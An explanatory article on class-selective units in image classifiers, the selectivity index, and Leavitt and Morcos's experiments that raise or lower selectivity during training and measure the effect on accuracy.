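# Training neural networks to have more or less class-selective units

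## What is class selectivity, and why change it during training?

A unit in an artificial neural network is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one category of input than to the rest. For example, a unit in an image classifier might respond strongly to pictures of cats and barely respond to anything else. Most networks trained to classify images contain such units. They have drawn a lot of attention from researchers who want to know how these networks work, partly because a "cat unit" is easier to name than most other parts of a network. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, raised and lowered class selectivity during training to see whether a network's accuracy depended on it.

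### Classifiers and their units

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class, such as cat 0.7, dog 0.2, car 0.05 and ship 0.05. Its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network labelled pictures and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a penalty called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the network had given "cat" only 0.1, the loss would have been about 2.3. Researchers then judge the network by its test accuracy, the share of pictures outside the training set that it classifies correctly. A network that does well on these pictures generalizes well.

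A network's hidden layers lie between the input pixels and the output probabilities. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, each hidden layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a channel or feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. One channel, with its activity averaged over all positions in the grid, counts as one unit. In networks without convolutions, a unit is a single neuron. Averaging a unit's activity over all images of one class gives its class-conditional mean activation for that class, so each unit has one number for cats, another for dogs, and so on.

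Cross-entropy depends only on the output probabilities and doesn't directly reward a hidden unit for specialising in cats, so it is puzzling that such units appear. They could be how the network tells classes apart, or they could be a by-product of training. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos's plain-language account of their work, compares the first possibility to a car's engine and the second to its exhaust.

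### The selectivity index

To study the matter one needs a number for how selective a unit is. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience, where researchers had long used similar ratios to describe the preferences of single brain cells. Let a be the largest of a unit's class-conditional means and b the average of its means over all the remaining classes. The selectivity index is then

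SI = (a − b) / (a + b)

Most of these networks set negative activity to zero, so a and b cannot be negative and the index ranges from 0 to 1. Here is the index for four hypothetical units and four classes.

| Unit | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | a | b | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all classes alike | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Prefers cats | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Responds only to cats | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
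| Different level for each class | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

The fourth unit shows a weakness that Morcos and colleagues acknowledged from the start, which is that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low score. If this unit's response always equalled its mean for the class shown, its activity alone would identify which of the four classes each picture belonged to. The unit that responds only to cats can only separate cats from the rest, yet it scores three times as high. So the index measures how far a unit favours one class, not how much it contributes to classification. Morcos and colleagues also repeated their experiments with mutual information, which counts information about several classes, and got qualitatively similar results.

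When there are many classes, an index near 1 also need not mean that a unit prefers a single class. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and a unit responds equally to ten of them and to nothing else. Then b is tiny, because it averages nine responses over 999 classes, and the index is about 0.98. A dead unit, which outputs zero for every input, would give 0/0, so researchers add a very small constant to the denominator, which makes the unit's score 0.

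### What removing units had shown by 2020

Before anyone manipulated selectivity directly, the standard way to test whether it mattered was ablation. Researchers set one unit's activity to zero in a trained network and measured how much worse the network performed. If the network relies mainly on selective units, removing them should hurt performance most.

Morcos and colleagues ran this test on a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. Selective units were no more important than unselective ones. On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, and most of the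 negative correlation came from the early layers. They also found that batch normalization, a common training step that rescales a layer's activity, produced networks with less selective units that withstood ablation better. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful. The correlations measure the damage from removing a unit from a given network, so they are only indirect evidence about generalization across networks. Later papers often summarise them a little loosely, as showing that selectivity is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with generalization.

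Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The overall figure barely moved because a 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, and the more selective a unit was, the larger its worst single-class loss tended to be. Each removal also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, but in these experiments the overall figure hides the losses mainly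 because it averages over so many classes.

The gains are clearer in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020), which deleted units from AlexNet and from VGG-19, a deeper network. In the first fully connected layer of each, deleting a unit tended to hurt less the more selective the unit was (correlations of −0.43 and −0.32), and deleting some selective units lowered the overall loss. Kanda and colleagues examined a group of selective units whose removal had helped, and found that removing one typically made the network worse at that unit's own category and better at the others.

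This study has two limitations. It tested only the five images in each category that the networks already handled best, so it covers only easy pictures. It also counted a unit as "non-selective" if its selectivity index was below the median, which for AlexNet was about 0.90. Kanda and colleagues' example of a non-selective unit has an index of 0.71, the same as the cat-preferring unit in the table above.

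### Removing many units at once

These results come entirely or mostly from deleting one unit at a time. Kanda and colleagues also deleted many units at once and varied the mix of units that remained. The networks did best when both selective and non-selective units remained, which you would not have guessed from the single deletions.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) used group removal as their main method. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a similar set of clothing images and CIFAR-10. They then ranked the units by several measures, including an information-theoretic measure related to the selectivity index, and removed them cumulatively from the top or bottom of the ranking. When they ranked all the units of a network together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found.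 But when they ranked each layer separately, removing the most selective units generally did the most damage.

Their explanation is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Units in early layers have low selectivity, but every later layer depends on their output. Units in deeper layers are more selective, but there are many more of them than the task requires. Ranking units by selectivity across the whole network therefore puts the indispensable early units at the bottom and the dispensable late ones at the top, which makes selectivity look useless or even harmful.

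I don't think the conflict is resolved, though, partly because Morcos and colleagues had also split their correlations by layer and still found the negative relationship in early layers, but none in later ones. Amjad and colleagues used a different kind of network and a different measure, and the layer-by-layer relationship they found was weak in networks with batch normalization, which most modern image classifiers use. The best way to remove a unit is also unsettled. In Morcos and colleagues' experiments, fixing a unit at its average activity did more harm than fixing it at zero, but it did slightly less harm in a few of Amjad and colleagues' experiments.

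*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) concludes that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some hardly at all.

### Why ablation could not settle the question

Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that more ablation would not clear this up, because the method has two built-in limits.

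One is that ablation acts on a finished network. During training, every other weight adjusted to the presence of the unit that the experimenter now takes away. Consider the bed unit again. Its removal shows that *this* network passes much of what it has learned about beds through one channel, so that bedrooms suffer when the channel goes. It does not show that a network of the same size, had something kept it from developing a bed unit in the first place, would have been any worse at bedrooms. It might have spread the same information over twenty channels. Whether a network needs to learn selectivity is a question about training, and ablation comes too late to answer it. (Nearly all of these studies also removed units only once training had ended, as Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, later pointed out.)

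The other limit is redundancy. Suppose that five units all respond similarly to beds. Removing any one of them has little effect because the other four remain, which could wrongly suggest that responding to beds is unimportant. Amjad and colleagues found something similar in one 500-unit layer of their CIFAR-10 network. They had to remove roughly the 250 highest-ranked units before the network lost its ability to classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full performance. Removing single units from such a layer reveals almost nothing. Removing units in groups helps with redundancy but doesn't solve the first problem.

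Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that rewards or penalises class selectivity across the network, so that all the weights could adapt to low or high selectivity from the beginning.

A network with no selective units could, in principle, still classify its inputs. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two classes and two units that are each either on or off. For pictures of one class, exactly one unit is on, and it is equally often the first or the second. For pictures of the other class, both are on or both are off, again equally often. Each unit is then on half the time whatever the class, so its two class-conditional means are equal and its index is 0, but the two units together always identify the class. Only an experiment can show whether ordinary training can find solutions like this at the scale of real image classifiers.

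### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Leavitt and Morcos test whether class selectivity is necessary by lowering it during training. If networks need selective units to represent classes well, test accuracy should fall as selectivity falls. If selectivity interferes with classification, as the negative correlations hinted, accuracy should rise. If selectivity is a by-product, accuracy should not change. The question applies only to the hidden layers, because the output layer has to be class-selective for the network to classify at all.

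Necessity is a matter of degree, and judging it requires knowing both how much accuracy a network loses and how far its selectivity was reduced. Unchanged accuracy at very low selectivity is strong evidence against necessity, provided that the selectivity has not just moved into weighted combinations of units. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a strong extra term in the loss can disturb training in ways unrelated to selectivity. Even if some networks can do without selective units, an ordinary network may still rely on its own, as the bedroom result suggests.

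*Sufficient* refers to the effect of raising selectivity. Because selective units are so common in both artificial and biological networks, Leavitt and Morcos expected that more selectivity would either improve accuracy or leave it unchanged. A fall in accuracy would count against sufficiency in this sense, whatever role the units play at their natural level. Sufficiency in the strict logical sense would mean that high selectivity guarantees good performance. That is false, because a layer in which every unit responds only to cats has a mean selectivity of 1 but cannot tell a dog from a ship.

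## How does a selectivity regularizer work?

To change selectivity during training, Leavitt and Morcos kept the usual classification loss and subtracted one extra term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

A term like this is a regularizer, meaning that it steers training toward networks with some property besides low error. Leavitt and Morcos kept the most common regularizer, weight decay, which penalises large weights, and added their own term, which acts on the units' activity. Mean selectivity is the selectivity index averaged over the hidden units, and the regularization scale α is a number the experimenter picks before training.

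If α is positive, more selectivity lowers the loss, so training pushes selectivity up. If α is negative, the two minus signs cancel, so selectivity adds to the loss and training pushes it down. If α is 0, the term vanishes and the regularizer has no effect on training.

This works only because the index is differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in a unit's activity changes the index by a tiny, calculable amount. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if the weight grew slightly (the gradient), then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Some other measures of selectivity have no useful gradient. One is precision, which Leavitt and Morcos used as a check. Among the images that excite a unit most, precision is the share that belong to the most common class. If the top 200 images include 80 cats, and no other class has more,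 precision is 0.4. A slight change in a weight usually leaves the same 200 images on top, so precision stays at 0.4 and its gradient is zero. Precision changes only in jumps, when one image displaces another.

### One training step

Networks train on small random groups of images called minibatches. With the regularizer switched on, a single step goes as follows.

1. The network processes the minibatch. Each hidden layer passes its responses through a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, and the regularizer reads the activity after that point.
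2. The program reduces each channel to one number per image, its average over the grid.
3. From those numbers it computes each unit's class-conditional means, using only the images in the minibatch.
4. It computes each unit's index, (a − b) / (a + b), with 10⁻⁷ as the small constant in the denominator.
5. It averages the index over the units within each layer, and then averages the layer figures.
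6. It multiplies the result by −α, adds it to the cross-entropy and computes the gradient of the sum for every weight in the network.
7. It moves each weight a little way against its gradient.

Step 6 takes no extra programming because PyTorch, an open-source library, derives gradients automatically from the forward calculation. Leavitt and Morcos used PyTorch, and so did Ranadive and colleagues when they later applied the regularizer to ImageNet.

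The order of averaging in step 5 affects the result. Suppose a toy network has two hidden layers. The first has two units with indices of 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The second has the four hypothetical units from the earlier table, with indices of 0, 0.71, 1 and 0.33, which average 0.51. Mean selectivity is then about 0.36. Averaging all six units at once would give 0.41, because the second layer has more units. Real networks tend to have far more channels in their deep layers than in their early ones. If the first layer has 64 channels and the last has 512, a pooled average gives the last layer eight times the weight of the first. Leavitt and Morcos averaged within layers first to reduce this bias, but this makes each unit in the 64-channel layer count eight times as much as one in the 512-channel layer.

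The average excludes the output layer, because that layer has to be class-selective and penalizing its selectivity would work directly against the cross-entropy loss.

### Which way each class mean moves

The software handles the gradient, but it is worth deriving by hand, because it shows what the regularizer does to a unit. The quotient rule gives

∂SI/∂a = [(a + b) − (a − b)] / (a + b)² = 2b / (a + b)²

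∂SI/∂b = [−(a + b) − (a − b)] / (a + b)² = −2a / (a + b)²

Because a and b cannot be negative, a stronger response to the preferred class raises the index (or leaves it unchanged if b is zero), and a stronger response to the other classes lowers it.

The unit that responds most to cats has class means of 6 for cats and 1 each for dogs, cars and ships, so a + b = 7. The derivative for a is 2/49, or about 0.041, and the derivative for b is −12/49, or about −0.245. Because b is the average of three class means, the derivative for each of them is a third of the derivative for b, which is −4/49, or about −0.082.

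At α = −1 the index is added to the loss, so gradient descent lowers the cat mean and raises the other three. If the means could move freely by exactly the size of their gradients, the cat mean would fall to 5.96, the others would rise to 1.08, and the index would drop from 0.714 to 0.693. At α = +1 the index is subtracted from the loss, so the changes reverse. The cat mean would rise to 6.04, the others would fall to 0.92, and the index would rise to 0.736.

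In a real network the means cannot move freely, because the same weights produce the unit's response to every image and the cross-entropy also affects those weights. Averaging weakens the regularizer's effect on each unit. In a network with 17 regularized layers, the index of each unit in a 64-unit layer enters the loss with a weight of 1/1,088.

As a unit becomes more selective and b shrinks toward zero, the derivative for a approaches zero and the derivative for b approaches −2/a. So for a unit that is already selective, the regularizer acts almost entirely on its response to the classes it does not prefer. A positive α lowers the unit's responses to dogs, cars and ships, and hardly changes its response to cats.

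The regularizer has practically no effect on a unit that responds only to cats in a given minibatch, whatever the sign of α. The derivative of its selectivity with respect to a is zero, and a ReLU passes no gradient back for an image on which its output is zero. Even a strongly negative α can't make the unit less selective until an image of another class activates it or the cross-entropy loss changes it.

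Step 4 takes a from whichever class has the highest mean in the current minibatch, and when α is positive, it favours that class further. In principle, this could lock units into whatever class they happened to prefer at the start, and Leavitt and Morcos ran separate checks for this side effect.

### How large the term is

ResNet18, an 18-layer network, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 after ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. At α = −1, the regularizer adds 0.35 to the cross-entropy of a network with that much selectivity. A network that guesses, giving each class a probability of 1/200, has a cross-entropy of ln 200, or about 5.3, so the regularizer is a minor part of the loss at the start of training. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is only about 0.11, about a third of the selectivity term.

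Because the index never exceeds 1, the size of the term cannot exceed the absolute value of α. Leavitt and Morcos tried scales from −100 to 100. At α = −30, a mean selectivity of 0.35 would add 10.5 to the loss, about twice the loss from guessing, so training could reduce the total more by making units less selective than by learning to tell the classes apart. With a positive α the total loss can fall below zero, which is harmless because training depends only on the slope of the loss.

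The size of the term is only a rough guide to the regularizer's influence, and training time is a more practical one. Judged by training time, the influence is fairly mild when α is within a couple of units of zero and drastic at the ends of the range. Leavitt and Morcos counted the epochs (full passes through the training images) that a network needed to reach 95% of its best test accuracy. ResNet18 needed a median of 35 epochs with ordinary training and up to 51 with α between −2 and 1. ResNet20, a network from the same family trained on CIFAR-10, needed 45 epochs, and values of α between −2 and 0.7 made no clear difference. Beyond these ranges, training took more than one and a half times as long, or the time varied widely from run to run.

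### Scaling and offset

Only some changes in a unit's activity change the index, and this determines how a network could satisfy the regularizer. The following results are derived algebraically from the index's definition, not from experiments.

Multiplying a unit's activity by a constant factor doesn't change the index, because the factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. Class means of 12, 2, 2 and 2 give 10/14, the same 0.71 as 6, 1, 1 and 1. Scaling down a unit's activity therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, as it would if the penalty were on activity itself. The only exception comes from the small constant in the denominator, which matters only for units that are already almost inactive. For example, a unit with means of 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁷ would score 0.63 instead of 0.71.

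Scaling a unit's activity changes the gradient but not the index. A unit with means of 0.6 and 0.1 has derivatives ten times as large as one with means of 6 and 1, so the regularizer acts more strongly on the activity of less active units.

Adding a constant does change the index. Raising every class mean of the cat-preferring unit by 5 makes the means 11, 6, 6 and 6, which lowers the index from 0.71 to 5/17, or about 0.29. But the unit's mean response to cats is still 5 higher than to any other class, and the next layer could recover the original signal by subtracting the constant. In networks with batch normalization, the next layer's normalization step does much of this subtraction automatically by removing each channel's average.

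The gradient even points partly in this direction. If all of a unit's class means rise together by the same small amount, the index changes at a rate of

−2(a − b) / (a + b)²

For the cat-preferring unit this is −10/49 (about −0.20), five times the effect of lowering the cat response alone. Training can also produce this effect easily, because batch normalization includes a learned constant for each channel, and raising that constant increases the unit's activity for every image on which the unit is already active. A negative α pushes the constant up. A low index alone therefore doesn't prove that a unit has lost its preference for cats.

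One alternative measure lacks this weakness. Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a regularizer based on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a quantity from signal detection theory that measures how well one can tell two overlapping distributions apart:

d′ = (a − b) / √(½(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Here σₐ² is the variance of the unit's activity for its preferred class and σ_b² is the variance for the other classes. The numerator is the same as in the selectivity index, but the denominator measures the spread of the activity instead of its overall level. Adding a constant to the activity therefore doesn't change d′. For example, if both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 2.5 for means of 6 and 1 and also for means of 11 and 6. Scaling the activity doesn't change d′ either, because the spread grows in proportion to the difference between the means.

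Measuring selectivity can also add an offset. The index makes sense only for activity that is never negative. With a = 1 and b = −1, for instance, it would require dividing by zero. In one control experiment, Leavitt and Morcos replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of the negative activity through, so they subtracted the minimum activity before computing the index. If the minimum is −2, this adds 2 to every class mean, and a unit with means of 6, 1, 1 and 1 scores 5/11, or 0.45, instead of 0.71. Index values from leaky-ReLU networks are therefore not directly comparable with those from ordinary ReLU networks.

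### Estimating class means from a minibatch

During training, the program can compute class means only from the current minibatch. Leavitt and Morcos used the entire test set to calculate the selectivity values they reported. The two estimates can differ a good deal because class means from a few images are noisy, and this noise raises the selectivity index.

This happens because a is the largest class mean in the sample. A unit whose true mean is 3 for every class has a true index of 0. In any sample, though, some class happens to include images that excite the unit more than usual, and its mean becomes a. The errors in the other class means largely cancel when they are averaged into b, so a is too high, b is about right, and the index is above zero. The bias tends to be larger with fewer images per class, because the errors are larger, and with more classes, because there are more chances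 for one to stand out.

The table shows the size of this effect for such a unit, assuming that its activity follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the images are spread evenly over the classes. Leavitt and Morcos used the minibatch sizes in every row except the last, which gives the set-up of Ranadive and colleagues. The apparent indices are illustrative calculations, and halving the standard deviation would roughly halve the inflation.

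| Network and data | Classes | Minibatch | Images per class in the minibatch | Apparent index | Images per class in the final measurement | Apparent index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 4,096 | 20 | 0.13 | 50 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 1,400 | 7 | 0.21 | 50 | 0.09 |
| ResNet20 and VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 256 | 26 | 0.08 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 256 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 50 | 0.10 |

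The problem is small on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet a unit with no class preference may have a selectivity index near 0.1, even in the final measurement. The most heavily penalised networks could therefore be less selective than the index suggests.

The calculation barely works on ImageNet. A random minibatch of 256 images contains, on average, only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, and nearly nine in ten of those appear just once. The other 774 or so have no class mean, and the formula for the index doesn't specify how to handle them. A program could leave them out. If it counted them as zeros instead, b would be less than a quarter of its proper size, and a unit that responded equally to every image would score about 0.63.

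Leaving them out is clearly better, but it has a drawback. With one image per class, a "class mean" is just the unit's response to one picture. The index then measures how much more strongly the unit responds to its best image than to the rest, and it cannot distinguish a unit that responds to cats in general from one that reacted to a single unusual photograph. A negative α therefore penalises any strong variation between images, whether or not it is related to class. The ImageNet regularizer, which averages over larger blocks of layers and leaves out the last block, did lower class selectivity as measured on 50,000 validation images. But it may well have suppressed other kinds of variation too, which could explain some of its effect on accuracy.

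Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, called the extension of their regularizer to datasets with many classes "an open problem". They did not explain why, but one plausible obstacle is the number of images per class in a minibatch. To have 20 images per class on ImageNet, as ResNet18 had on Tiny ImageNet, a minibatch would need about 20,000 images. A smaller minibatch could contain many images from each of a few dozen classes. The class means would then be accurate, but each step would compare a unit's responses to only those classes, out of 1,000, and the changed mix of images would also affect ordinary training. Keeping a running average of each class mean over many minibatches would also reduce the noise, but the older values would come from earlier versions of the network, and the gradient could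 act only through the images in the current minibatch.

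## How does accuracy change when selectivity is lowered or raised?

In the networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained, lowering selectivity barely reduced accuracy until hardly any selectivity remained, and it raised test accuracy on one of the two datasets. Raising selectivity reduced every network's accuracy, usually even at the smallest value of α they tried.

### Networks, seeds and significance tests

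They trained ResNet18 and the deeper ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. VGG16 is an older design that lacks the skip connections ResNets use to carry a layer's input past that layer. This version has one fully connected layer of 512 units instead of the original's two layers of 4,096 units each.

Twenty copies of each network were trained at each value of α, except for ResNet50, which had five. Each copy used a different random seed. The seed sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights, so the spread among copies measures how much accuracy varies by chance.

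Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, each with 500 training images and 50 further images. Leavitt and Morcos used the further images as their test set of 10,000. They set aside 50 of the training images per class for validation and trained on the other 450. On CIFAR-10 they trained on 45,000 images and validated on 5,000. They trained for 90 epochs on Tiny ImageNet and 200 on CIFAR-10, and kept the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so the test images did not affect the choice of epoch.

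The paper mostly uses t-tests to decide whether a value of α changed accuracy. A t-test compares the gap between two groups of runs with the spread inside each group. With more than a dozen values of α, chance alone would produce a "significant" result fairly often, so the paper applies a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The correction guards against false gains but makes small losses easier to miss, which matters because half of the paper's argument is that accuracy did *not* change. A rough calculation from the spread among the ResNet18 runs suggests that the test would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 percentage points.

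### Lowering selectivity

ResNet18 showed the clearest gain. After ordinary training, it classified 51.57% of the test images correctly and had a mean selectivity of 0.35. Every tested α from −0.1 to −2.5 improved on that accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 53.60% with α = −1, about 200 more correct answers out of 10,000, and mean selectivity there was 0.22. Accuracy typically varied by about 0.4 points from seed to seed, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a gain of this size.

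The gain shrank as the penalty got stronger. At α = −3, where mean selectivity was 0.12, accuracy was no longer detectably different from that of ordinary training. Beyond α = −3.5, where mean selectivity was 0.10, accuracy fell steadily.

Those last values are close to the lowest the index is likely to reach on this dataset, since a unit with no class preference would score about 0.09 by the earlier estimate. If that estimate is about right, ResNet18 matched its ordinary accuracy with almost no class preference left in its individual units. It would also explain why accuracy starts to fall around there. Once a unit has no class preference, a stronger penalty can lower its index only by making its activity vary less between images, relative to its average, and the network needs some of that variation to tell images apart. This reading is only plausible, because the estimate depends on an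 assumed spread of activity.

ResNet50 gained about 1 point of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos tested it only between α = −1 and α = 1, with five copies per value, and reported no significance test for the gain. An earlier version of their paper covered only the other three networks, so ResNet50 was a later check on the ResNet18 result, and its accuracy changed in the same direction.

On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy. After ordinary training, ResNet20 had a mean selectivity of 0.22 and an accuracy between 90% and 91%. Cutting its selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no detectable effect on accuracy. The first significant loss appeared at α = −1, where mean selectivity had fallen about threefold, to 0.07. These results support the factor of 2.5 that Leavitt and Morcos use in their summary, but not their claim elsewhere that ResNet20 learns more than three times the selectivity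 it needs for maximum accuracy.

Reducing ResNet20's selectivity by a factor of 20, to about 0.01, lowered its accuracy by about 2 percentage points. By the same rough estimate as before, units with no class preference would also have a selectivity of 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The network still classified well over 85% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. This is the strongest evidence that a network can classify images without class-selective units, provided that the selectivity has not moved into weighted combinations of units, which an index computed on single units cannot detect. ResNet20 originally got fewer than 10% of the images wrong, so a 2-point drop means about a fifth more mistakes. The drop became large only at α = −30 and below, where mean selectivity was 0.003 or less.

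In VGG16, even the weakest penalty, α = −0.1, significantly lowered accuracy (p = 0.004). The loss was small, at half a point for a fivefold cut in selectivity and about 1 point for a tenfold cut, to 0.03. Leavitt and Morcos's heading for these results, "improved or unaffected", therefore fits three of their four networks. They suggest that VGG16 differs because it naturally learns more selectivity than ResNet20, 0.35 against 0.22. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet18 also starts at 0.35 and it gained accuracy.

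Leavitt and Morcos suggest that units without a class preference can still support classification because the joint activity of several units separates the classes, as in the earlier example with two on-off units. They cite studies of the brain in which correlations between neurons make a signal easier to read out, but they did not test this explanation.

### Raising selectivity

Contrary to what Leavitt and Morcos had expected, ResNet18 lost accuracy at α = 0.1, the smallest value they tried, and kept losing it as α grew. By α = 5 it classified about 25% of the test images correctly, half its ordinary score. ResNet20 had lost 5 percentage points by α = 0.7 and then fell faster than ResNet18. At large α many of ResNet20's units died, so its mean selectivity stopped rising steadily with α. VGG16 declined more gently, but its loss was also significant at α = 0.1 (p = 0.02), and ResNet50 lost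 accuracy too.

The table puts both directions side by side.

| Network and data | Copies per α | Mean selectivity at α = 0 | Lowering selectivity | Raising selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 0.35 | 2 points better at α = −1; no detectable change at α = −3; worse beyond α = −3.5 | Worse from α = 0.1; about 25% accuracy at α = 5 |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | 5 | No figure given | About 1 point better | Worse |
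| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.22 | No detectable change at 2.5 times less selectivity; about 2 points worse at 20 times less | Worse from α = 0.1; 5 points worse at α = 0.7 |
| VGG16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.5 points worse at 5 times less selectivity; about 1 point worse at 10 times less | Worse from α = 0.1 |

In ResNet18, accuracy differed significantly between negative and positive α at magnitudes as small as 0.1. At a magnitude of 2, networks with a negative α were 6 points more accurate than networks with a positive α. In VGG16, the difference became significant at a magnitude of 0.3.

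Very high selectivity must lower ResNet18's accuracy, because its first layer has only 64 channels and everything the network learns about an image passes through them. If each channel responded to only one class, images from at least 136 of the 200 classes would produce no activity in that layer, and no later layer could tell those classes apart. This argument doesn't apply to ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, because its narrowest layers have 16 channels and there are only ten classes. Yet raising selectivity reduced ResNet20's accuracy more than ResNet18's, so a shortage of channels can't be the main reason for the loss.

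Slow training may account for some of the accuracy lost at extreme values of α. As noted earlier, ResNet18 took 35 epochs to get close to its best accuracy without the regularizer and up to 51 with a mild one. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes during training, was cut at epochs 35 and 50, so the slower networks apparently needed the second cut. Larger values of α could slow training further, but every ResNet18 stopped training at epoch 90, so some with a very large α might have improved with more time. This explanation hardly applies to the accuracy lost at α = 0.1, where the regularizer barely slowed training.

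### How general is the gain on Tiny ImageNet?

Twenty seeds make a result reliable for one network, one dataset and one way of training, but they don't show whether it holds on another dataset. Only two datasets were tested, and accuracy rose on Tiny ImageNet but at best held steady on CIFAR-10.

It is hard to say whether the data or the architecture is the cause, because Leavitt and Morcos did not train any of the networks on both datasets. Tiny ImageNet has 20 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class (450 against 4,500). With fewer images per class, a network can more easily fit quirks of its training set that don't carry over to new images, and many kinds of extra penalty reduce that tendency. ResNet18 also got nearly half its test images wrong, so it had more room to improve than ResNet20.

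The measured gain is slightly too high because α = −1 was chosen as the best setting by its test accuracy, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours a lucky one. The overestimate is probably around a tenth of a point, since the scores were so consistent and a wide range of α gave a gain, but anyone using the regularizer in practice would have to choose α on validation images.

Results from the d′ version of the regularizer raise a more serious doubt about ResNet18's accuracy gain from lower selectivity. Adding a constant to a unit's activations does not change its d′. The d′ and selectivity scores of individual units agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20. Accuracy again fell rapidly when training raised d′ and changed modestly when training lowered it, but ResNet18's gain disappeared. If lower class preference as such improved the network,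 lowering d′ should have produced some gain too. The comparison is imperfect because d′ has no upper limit, so the same α can have a much stronger effect. Still, the result weakens the claim that naturally learned selectivity reduces ResNet18's accuracy, and the gain could come from something peculiar to the selectivity index. The finding that networks can do without much of their selectivity does not depend on this gain.

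Leavitt and Morcos list the optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and minibatch size. They don't mention data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, though they may have used it. Augmentation is another way to stop a network from fitting quirks of its training images, so it could produce some of the same benefit as lowering selectivity.

Strong data augmentation and lower selectivity may provide some of the same benefit. In their robustness paper, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each picture and penalises the network for classifying them differently. Without any selectivity regularizer, AugMix lowered mean selectivity to roughly the level that α = −0.1 or −0.2 produces. ResNet18 gained some accuracy at those settings, so strong augmentation could already provide part of the regularizer's benefit.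 But AugMix lowered selectivity far less than α = −1, where the gain peaked, so combining the two might do better than either alone. Which of these happens is an open question, and the 2-point gain is best read as a gain over a plain baseline.

There is little evidence from repeat experiments, and it comes from overlapping groups of researchers. The robustness paper shows the same pattern on unaltered images for ResNet18 and ResNet20, but it has the same authors and uses the same recipe. Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, tested a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. At α = −1, the best setting for ResNet18, accuracy was nearly the same as with ordinary training. Networks penalised from the start were less accurate at α = −5 and stronger.

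The gain did not reappear on ImageNet, but this was a weak test. The penalty was not applied to the last block of layers, where selectivity is highest, and minibatches of 256 images gave very poor estimates of 1,000 class means. Most of the regularized runs also ended at epoch 20, whereas the usual PyTorch recipe for ImageNet first cuts the learning rate at epoch 30. ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet got close to its best accuracy only at its first cut, so a comparison at epoch 20 may be a poor guide to the networks' final accuracy. The finding that a moderate reduction in selectivity does no visible harm did carry over to this much larger dataset.

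### Is ordinary training at the edge of a cliff?

Leavitt and Morcos describe ordinary networks as "perched precariously at a performance cliff". They think training without a regularizer raises selectivity to the point where a further increase would reduce accuracy.

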